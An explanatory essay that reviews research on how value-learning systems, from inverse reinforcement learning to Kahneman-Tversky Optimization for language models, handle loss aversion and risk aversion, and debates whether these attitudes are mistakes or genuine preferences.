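Some absurd pairs may be simpler than the truth. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just lists what they do. In another, the person wants only to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such pairs are about as short as any pair that fits the behaviour. They conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. The results also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the true account is very short, but only if they already knew the true account.

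People often judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they think a few simple ones might be enough for a learner to infer the rest. For example, a learner could assume that a person's values are whatever they would endorse after thinking calmly, or that a bias measured in a task with a known reward also applies elsewhere. Asking people directly doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because speech is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

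### Doing better than the person

A system that only imitated people would not need to separate their values from their mistakes. It could refuse the coin flip because the person would refuse it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the separation becomes essential when a system is supposed to make better decisions than people do. With a perfectly accurate model of a person, a system can only copy that person. To improve on the person's decisions, it needs a model of their mistakes so that it can work out which parts of their behaviour to drop and which to keep.

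Christiano also assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do in any situation. Even then, he sees no general method for working out what the person wants. Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but more accurate predictions don't show which of the predicted behaviours are mistakes. He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full.

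The argument is weaker for narrow tasks, as Christiano accepts. If someone driving to work takes a wrong turn, a simple model of error is good enough, because nobody seriously thinks they wanted to go the wrong way. The simple model fails for small bets, even though they also look like a narrow task, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is a mistake to refuse a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10.

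A designer may be able to avoid modeling every mistake by giving people more time and information, then trusting the choices they make. This seems a sensible way to deal with slips and misunderstandings, but it rests on the normative assumption that slower, better-informed choices are closer to what people value. Someone who still refuses a bet after thinking for a week could be expressing a value or repeating a habit.

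### What intervention can add

A learner could also change what happens to people and see how they respond. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this reveals a bias in some cases. Their simulated users choose repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, learning from experience and leaning towards the options that seem to succeed most often. An observer sees which options they choose, but not whether those options succeed.

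Some users misperceive results in a fixed way. For example, if a user overlooks one success in five, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 40 percent of the time. The user will then behave exactly like someone who perceives results accurately and whose option succeeds 40 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish these two users. In their simulations, even the best possible classifier was right only half the time.

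Other users have confirmation bias: the more confident they are in an option, the more they discount its failures. The observer can test for this by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. A user with accurate perception gives up on it, while a strongly biased user keeps choosing it. In one simulation, the user's next choice after 16 forced failures was enough to identify the bias about 95 percent of the time, assuming both types of user were equally common. The general proof guarantees success only after 260 forced failures.

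Forcing failures does not reveal the user who overlooks one success in five, because that user sees failures accurately. It reveals confirmation bias only because that bias grows with the user's confidence. The λ in the value function is more like the first user's fixed misperception than like confirmation bias, because it multiplies every loss by the same amount whatever the person believes.

The proofs also assume that the observer knows how users learn and what form their bias might take. Biechy and colleagues say their model leaves out risk preferences and other influences on real choices. They have not tested the method on people. They also say that 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate results.

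These findings don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Biechy and colleagues assume that users want their options to succeed. Under that assumption, their intervention reveals whether a user has a distorted view of the world. It could not separate the two accounts of the loss-averse person, because under either account the person would respond identically to any series of wins and losses that an observer could arrange.

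Intervention is more useful when a refusal might come from a mistaken belief. Suppose someone weighs losses and gains equally but refuses a coin flip for +$15 or −$10 because they think they have a 65 percent chance of losing, which would mean an average loss of $1.25. The learner could test this without deception by letting them watch the coin land a few hundred times. If they then accept, their mistaken belief about the odds caused the refusal. If a person still refuses after learning that the coin is fair, the learner can rule out that mistake, but it still has to decide whether to respect or correct the person's extra dislike of losing.

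## Can a more realistic model of choice repair the inference?

A more realistic model of choice might stop a learner from mistaking a person's dislike of losing for a taste for risk, which can happen when the learner fits a smooth utility function to someone who takes D over C. It can't settle whether the learner should respect or correct that dislike. Researchers have built prospect theory into the learner, replaced its averages with more cautious measures of risk, and trained neural networks to infer people's biases from examples. Of these approaches, prospect theory makes the most specific assumptions about people and the neural networks make the fewest.

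### Prospect theory inside the learner

The inverse risk-sensitive method that Ratliff and Mazumdar proposed in 2017 uses the prospect-theory value function, but with separate exponents for gains and losses, so the learner has to estimate λ and two values of ρ.

The learner starts with a random guess at these parameters and works out how a person who had them would value each action. The noisy-rational formula turns the values into probabilities, and the learner checks how probable the recorded actions would have been. Then it calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to make the recorded actions more probable. It takes a step in that direction and repeats the process. The gradient is hard to calculate because changing a parameter also changes the value of every later state. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the gradient obeys an equation much like the one for the values,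 so the learner can solve both by repeated updating.

In their tests, the learner was given the reward in every state and only had to find the person's attitudes. That is much easier than the usual IRL problem, where the reward is unknown.

One test used 10,000 journeys through a grid world by a simulated agent that weighed losses twice as heavily as gains. The learner assigned an average of 1.5 percent of the probability to the wrong actions when it used the prospect-theory function, and 5.4 percent when it used an exponential function, which can't curve one way for gains and the other way for losses. Both versions reproduced the agent's most likely route, so a learner can be wrong about someone's attitudes and still predict most of what they do.

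The ride-sharing test combined real Uber prices from Washington, D.C. with simulated passengers. Every three minutes, a passenger chose between riding at the current price, which ranged from 1 to 2.2 times the usual fare, and waiting. Waiting made the trip less satisfying, but the price might fall. At 1.4 times the usual fare, it had a 35 percent chance of returning to normal within three minutes. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride, and the learner matched the passengers' behaviour to within about 1 percent. The researchers had chosen both the passengers' attitudes and their rewards, so the test shows that the algorithm works but provides little evidence about real passengers.

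The method handles C and D in an unexpected way, because it doesn't apply the value function to amounts of money. It applies it to the difference between what happens and what the person expected from the action. Ratliff and Mazumdar made this choice partly because applying the curve directly to rewards makes learning converge poorly. For a one-off gamble, the value is the number z at which v(outcome − z) averages zero. With λ = 2 and an exponent of 0.7, the value of D solves

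0.1 × (50 − z)^0.7 = 0.9 × 2 × z^0.7

which gives $0.79. C comes out at $0.88, so this person would choose C. Someone with the same λ and ρ who counts from zero chooses D, because D can't lose money. But D falls short of any positive expectation nine times in ten, and here each shortfall counts as a loss. At this exponent, the learner needs a λ above 2.04 to explain the choice of D, compared with 1.23 for a person who counts from zero. It would therefore overestimate the loss aversion of someone whose λ is 1.5.

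The two choices that most Americans made in the survey by Chapman and colleagues are a bigger problem. If the exponents for gains and losses are equal, the method values a coin flip as a weighted average in which the worse outcome always gets the same share of the weight. Accepting a flip that wins $10 or loses $12 requires that share to be below 45 percent, but preferring a sure $5.90 to a flip for $15 or nothing requires it to be above 61 percent. The method can produce both choices only if the exponent for gains is at least 7.5 times the exponent for losses.

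This happens because adding a sum to every outcome of a gamble raises its value by the same amount, even if some outcomes fall below what the person started with. Tversky and Kahneman's students didn't behave this way. Adding $70 to the gambles raised their median answer by only $37. Although loss aversion and risk aversion have separate parameters, the two act almost like a single parameter on coin flips.

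### Robots that expect caution

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of prospect theory that does measure gains and losses from zero. Its robot applies the value function to rewards, adds probability weighting, and puts the result into the noisy-rational formula. This model can produce a preference for D over C, and with λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7 it can also produce both of the American choices. Kwon and colleagues tested it with real people, whereas Tung and colleagues later tested a learner of this general kind on simulated users.

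In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped whether the light had a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of turning red, although at 5 percent it was cheaper on average to drive on. The prospect-theory and noisy-rational models predicted behaviour about equally well at 95 percent, but the prospect-theory model was much more accurate at 5 percent.

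A second task involved building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. Ten others built towers with the robot in a laboratory and chose the stable one in 75 percent of trials. When the robot assumed noisy rationality, it kept reaching for the cups people wanted. When it used the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for that robot fell just short of statistical significance.

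The better fit in the online tower study was almost guaranteed, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the choices they had fitted it to, and no value of β lets the noisy-rational model give the lower-scoring option more than half the probability. The laboratory results are more impressive because better predictions helped people perform a task, but ten people is a small sample.

We can't learn much about loss aversion from either task. The towers offered only gains, so λ has no effect, and any ρ below about 0.97 makes the stable tower better. The driving task offered only losses, so λ multiplies the value of both options equally. If the late fine is $30, a 5 percent chance of a $500 ticket costs less on average, at $25. Curvature would also make people gamble to avoid the sure fine, so within this model they must have stopped because they gave the small chance of a ticket too much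 weight. By Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, people weight a 5 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 11 percent, which is enough to explain stopping. Kwon and colleagues' model could represent loss aversion and risk aversion separately, but their experiments included no mixed gambles from which it could learn the difference.

### Measures of risk

Other researchers avoid choosing a value function for money. Majumdar and colleagues introduced one such method in 2017, and *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it. The learner assumes that people judge uncertain costs by a risk measure, a rule that turns the possible costs and their probabilities into one number. The simplest example is the average, and another is the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes.

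A curved utility function changes the value of each outcome but not its probability, while the risk measures in this method keep the amounts the same and give more weight to bad outcomes. The two approaches differ when people get richer. Suppose one person has a utility function with an exponent of 0.63 and another always gives the worse side of a coin flip two-thirds of the weight. Both value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $33. If each outcome rises by $1,000, the first person values the flip at almost $1,050, its average payoff, because the curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The second values it at about $1,033, still $17 below the average.

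Singh and colleagues require the measure to be coherent, which means that it obeys four rules:

- An option that never costs more than another can't be riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost adds exactly that much risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Combining two uncertain costs never creates more risk than the two had separately.

Any measure that obeys these rules equals the highest average cost across some set of possible probability distributions.

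This also explains behaviour that no utility function can. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays $10. Someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case, would value a draw from it at $3 for either colour, compared with $5 for a draw from the first.

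Singh and colleagues tried the method with ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The method identified driving styles ranging from highly cautious to indifferent to risk, using about a minute of driving per person. It predicted their driving better than a model that assumed indifference to risk, especially when a collision was possible.

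The pessimist described earlier, who gives the worse side of a coin flip double weight, values C at $2 and D at $2.63, so they choose D. They also choose a sure $5 over D and accept a coin flip for +$20 or −$6. The risk measure therefore predicts all three choices that exponential utility could not fit, and it does so without any loss aversion. For someone who really is loss averse, its predictions are correct but its explanation of the choices is wrong.

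It can't produce both American choices, because the rule about fixed costs leads to the same contradiction as in Ratliff and Mazumdar's method.

| Model | D over C, a sure $5 over D, and accepting +$20 or −$6 | Both American majority choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | No | No |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Yes, for example with λ = 2.1 and exponents of 0.7 | Only with very unequal exponents |
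| Coherent risk measure applied to money | Yes | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

A designer could keep the risk measure by weighting losses differently in the cost function and using the risk measure only for caution about probabilities. Singh and colleagues consider learning a cost function and a risk measure together. But the learner would then have two unknowns, and changing either one could explain the same choices. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, note that the existing proof that behaviour can identify the risk measure assumes the costs are known, and that the general question remains largely open.

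Cheng and colleagues address the problem by designing the questions. They prove that enough randomly chosen questions will identify a person's costs and risk measure if the true ones are on a finite list of candidates. In simulations, well-chosen questions identified them much faster. A list of risk measures applied to plain money would not include one that fits a person who makes both American choices, so the guarantee wouldn't cover that person. Such people would be common among clients of automated financial advice, where Cheng and colleagues suggest using the method.

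### Learning the bias instead of choosing it

All of these methods require someone to specify in advance how a person departs from rationality. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a neural network could learn this from examples. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do. Once the network has learned how the person plans, the learner can search for rewards that would lead such a planner to the observed behaviour.

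Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out unless the learner has extra information. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of supplying it. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 examples and had it infer the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but had it start from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly. Both versions also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

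Shah and colleagues simulated people in randomly generated grid worlds. Some procrastinated, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged how often their moves would fail. Half also made random errors. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the learner inferred. The average was 89.5 percent when the learner was trained with known rewards, compared with 79.7 percent when the same kind of network assumed noisy rationality and 67.0 percent when it assumed perfect rationality. The version trained without known rewards averaged about 85 to 86 percent, but it earned almost nothing without its starting assumption that people plan well.

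Learning the bias therefore earned about 10 percentage points more than assuming noisy rationality. But the network planned only approximately, which lost about as much as the learning gained. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, exact calculation earned 98.1 percent of the maximum, and the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation dwarfs the benefit of learning the bias. That seems fair for the six simulated people who made no random errors, since exact calculation with a slightly wrong model beat this network for all of them. But it's too pessimistic for those who did make random errors. For two of them, the exact method earned less than 9 percent and the network earned at least 79 percent.

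None of the simulated people was loss averse. If one were, whoever wrote down the known rewards would decide whether loss aversion counts as a mistake. For example, the improved version of C pays $1 more than D on average, but someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 still turns it down. If the examples record the reward as dollars, the network learns that this person plans badly when money is at stake, and the learner recommends C. If the examples record losses at double their size, the network learns that this person plans well, and the learner recommends D.

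Shah and colleagues suggested a middle ground in which designers supply the general form of a bias and the learner works out the details. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their learner assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that the number depends on the situation. It correctly predicted the next action of 52 people in a street-crossing game 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent for a standard method. For 47 people in a driving game, accuracy rose from 62.9 to 71.8 percent. These results are better evidence than simulations that a more realistic model of choice improves prediction, but they don't show that the inferred rewards are closer to what the players wanted. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for attitudes to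 loss.

### When a bias helps the learner

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the bias.

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee. A perfectly rational person chooses tea every time, however much more they like it. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 chooses tea 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 unit more to them and 99 percent of the time if it is worth 5 units more, so a learner can estimate the strength of the preference from how often they choose coffee. Consistent biases can help in the same way. In one of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds, a rational person always takes the long way round to a large reward. A short-sighted person does the same if a nearby square is worthless but stops there if it holds a small reward. The learner can therefore tell what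 the nearby square is worth to the person only if the person is short-sighted.

In a simulated driving task with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner got almost no information about which set was right. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the learner got about half of the information it needed to identify the right set.

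Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of departure from rationality in small random environments. Seven could make inference better than it was with a rational person. The exception was based on prospect theory. It replaced each reward with its logarithm (after adding 1) and multiplied losses by a constant. A likely reason is that someone with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person who has different rewards. They plan perfectly, so they make no planning mistakes that could provide extra clues, and the logarithm makes large rewards look more alike. Loss aversion may therefore be one of the biases that help a learner least.

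A learner that assumed noisy rationality when the person had some other bias could still reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the person's behaviour completely. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. That is encouraging for a learner that knows a person weighs losses differently but has only a rough estimate of λ. However, all the people in this study were also simulated. Chan and colleagues also say that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

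### Prospect theory in language models

The best-known use of prospect theory in machine learning today is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which has little to do with gambles. The method, proposed by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), trains language models on single responses that people have marked as good or bad. Its main rival, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs pairs of responses and a record of which one people preferred.

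KTO starts from a copy of the language model made before this stage of training. For each response it computes r, the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become since then. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average of r over the responses that the model currently produces. The penalties are

penalty for a good response = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

penalty for a bad response = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

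where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training makes good responses likelier and bad ones less likely. With β and both weights set to 1, a response one unit above the reference point has a penalty of 0.27 if it is good and 0.73 if it is bad. The S-shaped σ replaces the prospect-theory curve, which was numerically unstable, and λ_D and λ_U replace λ. A larger β makes the curve level off sooner, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as more caution over gains and more risk-seeking over losses. They leave out probability weighting because people never see the probabilities of a language model's responses.

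KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO belongs to a broad family of methods that implicitly assume people have a value function with a reference point. In their comparison, methods in this family did at least as well as two methods outside it, though the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

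This success doesn't mean that KTO corrects for loss aversion. Suppose an answer contains advice worth 3 units to the reader and an error that does 2 units of harm. A reader who counts the error double values the answer at 3 − 4 = −1 and marks it as bad. A learner that corrected for the doubling would recover a value of +1 and make the answer more likely. KTO uses the mark uncorrected and makes the answer less likely. Changing λ_U alters the strength of this update but not its direction.

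In that sense KTO reproduces the bias, and its stated aim is to maximise human utility as prospect theory describes it, including the distortions. In practice it hardly models the bias, because nobody measures the readers' λ. The gains and losses in the formula are changes in the probability of a response, so λ_D and λ_U set how much weight desirable and undesirable examples get in training. If an assistant recommended C to one user and D to another, and they marked C as bad and D as good, KTO would train it to recommend D more often, whether the users were loss averse, overweighted long shots or urgently needed $50.

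The paper illustrates loss aversion with someone who accepts $60 instead of a gamble that pays $100 with 80 percent probability and $60 otherwise. No amount of loss aversion can explain that choice, because the gamble never pays less than $60.

Later work has taken the formula further from psychology. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026) describes λ_D and λ_U as settings that handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses similar weights to train simulated robots on behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The paper links the weights to loss aversion but sets them from the number of examples of each kind. If there are 900 safe examples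 and 100 unsafe ones, and the two groups have equal total importance, each unsafe example gets nine times the weight of a safe one. This may be good engineering, but the weights don't measure how people feel about losses.

### Reference points, data and changing people

A learner that uses prospect theory needs the right reference point, which is what people compare outcomes with. Kwon and colleagues used zero, Ratliff and Mazumdar in effect used the person's expectations, and KTO uses the language model's average output. With the wrong reference point, the inference can still fail. For example, someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 who was expecting $5 chooses C over D. A learner that is given their correct ρ but assumes a reference point of zero will infer that their λ is below 1.23. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which uses prospect theory to model people in games with AI agents,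 still takes the reference point as given. It also defines λ as greater than 1, which excludes loss-tolerant people.

Realistic models also need more data. In one of Ratliff and Mazumdar's tests, the learner needed about 3.6 times as many journeys to halve its error. Kwon and colleagues warn that with too few observations, the extra parameters may fit chance patterns in the data. A robot can watch someone stack cups many times, but few people make enough large financial decisions for a learner to estimate four or five parameters from them.

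The parameters may not stay the same, either. Fitted values of λ depend on the range of amounts on offer, and Kim and colleagues note that parameters from laboratory tasks often differ between sessions for the same person. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, examine a related problem, in which people are still finding out what they like. If the system inferring their preferences knows only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can find the best action, but no method can guarantee to recover the full reward function. If the person is noisy-rational and their estimates settle quickly enough, the system can recover the rewards from how often they take each action. Both results depend on a true reward that stays fixed while the person learns about it, so they don't apply when a person's attitude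 to losses changes with the choices on offer.

Another option is to change how people answer until the simple model fits them. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, because it would make their behaviour more informative. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) pursues a similar idea for RLHF, where the learner has to assume some rule by which people compare two sequences of actions, such as the total reward along the way or how close each sequence came to the best possible decisions. These rules can favour different sequences, so the paper studies ways to get people to follow the rule that the learner assumes. For C and D, this could mean teaching people to compare averages. They would then say the two gambles are equally good, and their answers would not reveal how much they mind losing $4.

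## Are loss aversion and risk aversion mistakes or part of what people want?

Suppose an assistant has to sell an old lamp for someone whose past choices fit λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7. A shop will pay $5 for it. For a $10 fee, the assistant could instead list it online, where it has a 50 percent chance of selling for $50, or enter it in an antiques auction, where it has a 10 percent chance of selling for $310. If nobody buys the lamp, the owner gives it away and loses the fee.

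The table shows the value of each option if the assistant honours both loss aversion and risk aversion, if it ignores only loss aversion, and if it ignores both and considers only average dollars.

| Option | Honour both (λ = 2, ρ = 0.7) | Ignore loss aversion (λ = 1, ρ = 0.7) | Ignore both (λ = 1, ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: $5 for certain | 3.09 | 3.09 | 5 |
| Online: even chance of +$40 or −$10 | 1.60 | 4.11 | 15 |
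| Auction: 10% chance of +$300, otherwise −$10 | −3.60 | 0.91 | 21 |

Each policy leads to a different sale. The assistant already knows λ and ρ exactly, and observing more choices would not help it pick a policy, because choices alone cannot show whether an attitude is a value or a mistake.

The assistant could also honour the attitudes only in some settings. Suppose it has ten such lamps to sell. The shop would pay $50 for all of them, while ten online listings would earn $150 on average, with about a 1 percent chance of losing money overall. Someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 who looked at the total would much prefer the listings, even though they would turn down each one separately. So someone still has to decide whether the assistant should apply this person's loss aversion to each sale or to the year's total.

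### Loss aversion without risk

If people showed the same attitudes when there was no risk, that would be a reason to think the attitudes were mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one random box, which is a 90 percent chance of $25. The "mirror" version paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values it at less than that is making an error.

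To measure loss aversion, Oprea offered sets of boxes in which half held −$10 and half held a prize, which rose in steps of $2. Participants could take the boxes or take nothing. In the mirror version, taking the boxes when the prize is $16 pays $3 for certain, so someone who holds out for a prize of $18 is turning down a certain gain of $3.

Many people did something like this. In the main experiment, with 184 participants recruited online, apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. The usual signs of probability weighting, such as overvaluing a 10 percent chance of $25 and undervaluing a 90 percent chance, were about 97 percent as strong. People who deviated more in the lotteries also tended to deviate more in the mirrors (a correlation of 0.62), and three-quarters said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

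Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options. People take shortcuts that happen to produce the patterns prospect theory describes. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. He argues that policymakers should not treat these patterns as part of people's welfare. If he is right, the assistant shouldn't sell the lamp to the shop merely because λ is 2.

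But he doesn't deny that real loss aversion exists, and his results are consistent with it. When he tested 113 students with stakes five times as high, apparent loss aversion in mirrors was only 54 percent as strong as in lotteries. The rest could be a real dislike of losing, or risk could make a problem harder to think about.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarises on the blog Data Colada. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about a set of boxes, half of which held $16 and half nothing. One question, for example, asked for the chance of receiving $16 in the mirror version, which is zero because everyone receives $8. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was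 at or close to what it paid, while the median valuations of the lotteries still fitted prospect theory.

Participants showed other signs of confusion. About 21 percent valued a 10 percent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 percent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Even among those who made no errors on the questions, 12.4 percent did so.

Careless answers can look like the choices prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average. That is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50, the same pattern as probability weighting. Carelessness could also explain why errors in lotteries and mirrors are correlated, since a careless person is likely to be careless about both. In a revised abstract that Wu (2025) posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*,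 the four critics also attribute the apparent loss aversion to noisy answers.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to their use of the median. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the average mirror value was wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and about 75 percent of individual deviations went in that direction. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the median can be correct when the average is not. Suppose ten people value a mirror worth $22.50. Six give the correct value, three say $16.50 and one says $24.50. The median is $22.50, but the average is $20.90.

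Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. People who made more errors also deviated more in the lotteries, which can't be explained by mistaking a mirror for a lottery. He thinks the errors mostly measure how little effort people made.

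This reply shows that some people who passed the test still made errors with mirrors, but the direction of those errors is weak evidence for Oprea's account. A random answer between $0 and $25 is too high nine times out of ten for a mirror worth $2.50, so carelessness would also produce lopsided errors. Oprea might answer that carelessness is one of the shortcuts he has in mind. It would then matter whether people are as careless in ordinary decisions as they were in his experiment, and the comparison with earlier studies suggests that they usually aren't.

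Experiments with simpler questions have produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly the same choices with lotteries as with mirrors. Wu's experiment, which also used simple choices between two options, found large differences between the two.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make these errors without risk but argues that this supports prospect theory, because Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They also never presented loss aversion or probability weighting as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

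Much of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for choices that reflect a person's welfare, while most economists use it for whatever people choose. But Wakker's point matters in practice, because even if loss aversion is a mistake, a learner has to measure it to remove it.

### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) examines the method behind the mirror experiments and compares it with two others. The paper calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information, who knew the person's aims and could calculate perfectly, would have chosen differently. A good assistant would be in roughly that position. The paper's experiments included more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

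They studied caution over small gains and the common ratio effect, but not loss aversion, because none of their gambles involved a possible loss. The common ratio effect is a change in preference when the chances of winning shrink by the same proportion. For example, someone might prefer $23 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $30, but prefer a 16 percent chance of $30 to a 20 percent chance of $23. Under expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by five should not change the preference.

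When people chose between a sure amount and a gamble, the sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average in half of the choices and $1 below it in the other half. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. The researchers then tested in three ways whether this caution was a mistake.

In one test, people filled in the probabilities and payments before they chose, to show whether they understood the options. They made errors in filling these in only 11 percent of the time. They took the sure amount 75 percent of the time when they had described the options correctly and 67 percent when they hadn't, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. But this test misses some mistakes. In riskless choices with a correct answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in everything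 correctly.

Another test asked people to rate their confidence out of 100. They took the sure amount only 43 percent of the time when their rating was below 50, compared with 78 percent otherwise. If low confidence indicates a mistake, then the mistake is gambling. But a follow-up with 600 people suggests that low confidence usually doesn't indicate a mistake, because someone can be sure that a gamble is worth taking and unsure that it will pay. For half of the risky choices made with less than full confidence, people's main reasons included that the option they chose might turn out badly. They gave a main reason that implied a poor decision for only 22 percent of these choices.

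The last test, a version of Oprea's method, used riskless tasks that resembled the gambles. People chose the counterpart of the sure option 64 percent of the time, although it was correct only half the time, which looks like the same bias. When people had to describe each option before choosing, the figure fell to 55 percent. It was 71 percent among those whose descriptions showed that they thought the task involved risk, and 53 percent among the others. Much of the similarity therefore came from people who had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles.

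Bernheim and colleagues also ran an experiment closer in format to Oprea's, with the same display for tasks with and without risk. In the first half, people who answered all the comprehension questions correctly chose the safer-looking option 49 percent of the time without risk and 81 percent of the time with it. This is hard to reconcile with Oprea's view that such questions mainly measure effort. If people who made errors were just relying more on shortcuts, they should have been more cautious about real gambles too, but they were slightly less cautious.

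These results make it harder to dismiss caution over gains as confusion. They don't show that the caution is part of what people want, because passing a test for one kind of mistake can't rule out the others. They also don't change the evidence on loss aversion. After the mirror dispute, the evidence that loss aversion is a mistake is doubtful, and there is no comparable evidence that it isn't. An assistant would therefore have only slightly better grounds for honouring ρ than for honouring λ.

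### Correcting for loss aversion

Many expected-utility theorists would treat loss aversion as a mistake whatever the experiments found, because they think a rational person judges outcomes by how much they end up with. Lejarraga and Hertwig give the example of someone who finds a €100 note at lunchtime and loses it by dinner. The person's wealth is the same as it was that morning, so expected utility theory treats them as no worse off. But the theory treats risk aversion, which it represents by the curvature of a person's utility function, as a matter of taste.

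In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker proposed a way to apply this view. As Wakker describes it, they used prospect theory to remove the distortions from people's choices and recover their underlying preferences, which they considered a better guide to welfare. In the lamp example, a simple version of this correction would set λ to 1 and keep ρ at 0.7, so the assistant would list the lamp online.

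A strict expected-utility theorist would go further, because ρ also measures curvature around a reference point. The saver from earlier, who has $3,000 and a utility equal to the square root of their total money, has an expected utility of 54.82 from the shop, 54.91 from the online listing and 54.96 from the auction. They are risk averse, but their utility function is almost straight over such small amounts. So we can treat curvature as taste without keeping the fitted ρ. If the curvature belongs to total wealth, the lamp should go to the auction.

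The problem with this view is that it treats so many ordinary choices as mistakes. The curvature of utility over total wealth can't sensibly explain caution over a few dollars, so anyone who holds this view has to call that caution an error too, even though Bernheim and colleagues found it in people who had described their options correctly.

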